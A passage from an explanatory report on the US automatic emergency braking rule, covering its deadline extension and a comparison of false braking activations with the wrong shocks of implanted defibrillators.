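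The standard is in force, but manufacturers don't have to comply yet. In November 2024 NHTSA granted parts of the industry's petitions but left the rule largely unchanged, according to its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The trade association went to court in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold a month later. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, which safety advocates call an unnecessary delay, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). The 2029 deadline stands unless the agency completes the change, although some outlets reported the extension as final. The proposal would also clarify the permitted test speeds and add a procedure to check that the car detects its own malfunctions,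 according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*.

### What carries over from defibrillators

Kilometres driven can replace patient-months as the measure of exposure, and manufacturers can record them automatically. Hyundai already used data sent from customers' cars in its investigation. Regulators could ask for the number of false activations per million kilometres for each software version instead of relying on complaints.

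Testing with the action disabled should work even better in cars than in defibrillators. To show with 95% confidence that the false activation rate is below 1.2 per million km, a manufacturer would need 2.5 million km without a false activation, which 125 cars drive in a year. The drivers' reactions also replace much of the expert review. If the system would have braked and the driver carried on at the same speed without hitting anything, the activation was almost certainly false. If the driver braked or swerved, someone still has to look at the video.

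Once the cars are on sale, that kind of review is much rarer than for implanted defibrillators. A driver who complains about a false activation often has only a memory of it, and a dealer who tries to reproduce it needs the same light, road and traffic. Storing a few seconds of video and sensor data around every activation would solve most of this problem, although it would also record other people on the road.

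Braking settings don't transfer easily between vehicles. A loaded truck needs more distance to stop, so its braking system has to trigger earlier and on weaker evidence. The type of load also matters, because liquid in a tanker moves around during hard braking. NHTSA has received 18 complaints about false braking in Freightliner trucks, some of which stopped completely in their lane.

The largest difference from a defibrillator is who gets hurt. A defibrillator's wrong shocks and missed arrests affect the same person. With AEB, the owner gets much of the protection, but the driver behind shares the danger of a false activation. Most drivers are sometimes in front and sometimes behind, so the risks partly even out. They don't even out for a motorcyclist, who has no such system and is badly exposed in a collision with the car ahead. A doctor can ask a patient how many wrong shocks are acceptable,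 but a carmaker can't ask the motorcyclist about false activations, so a regulator has to set the limit. The US standard limits false activations only for a steel plate and a pair of parked cars.
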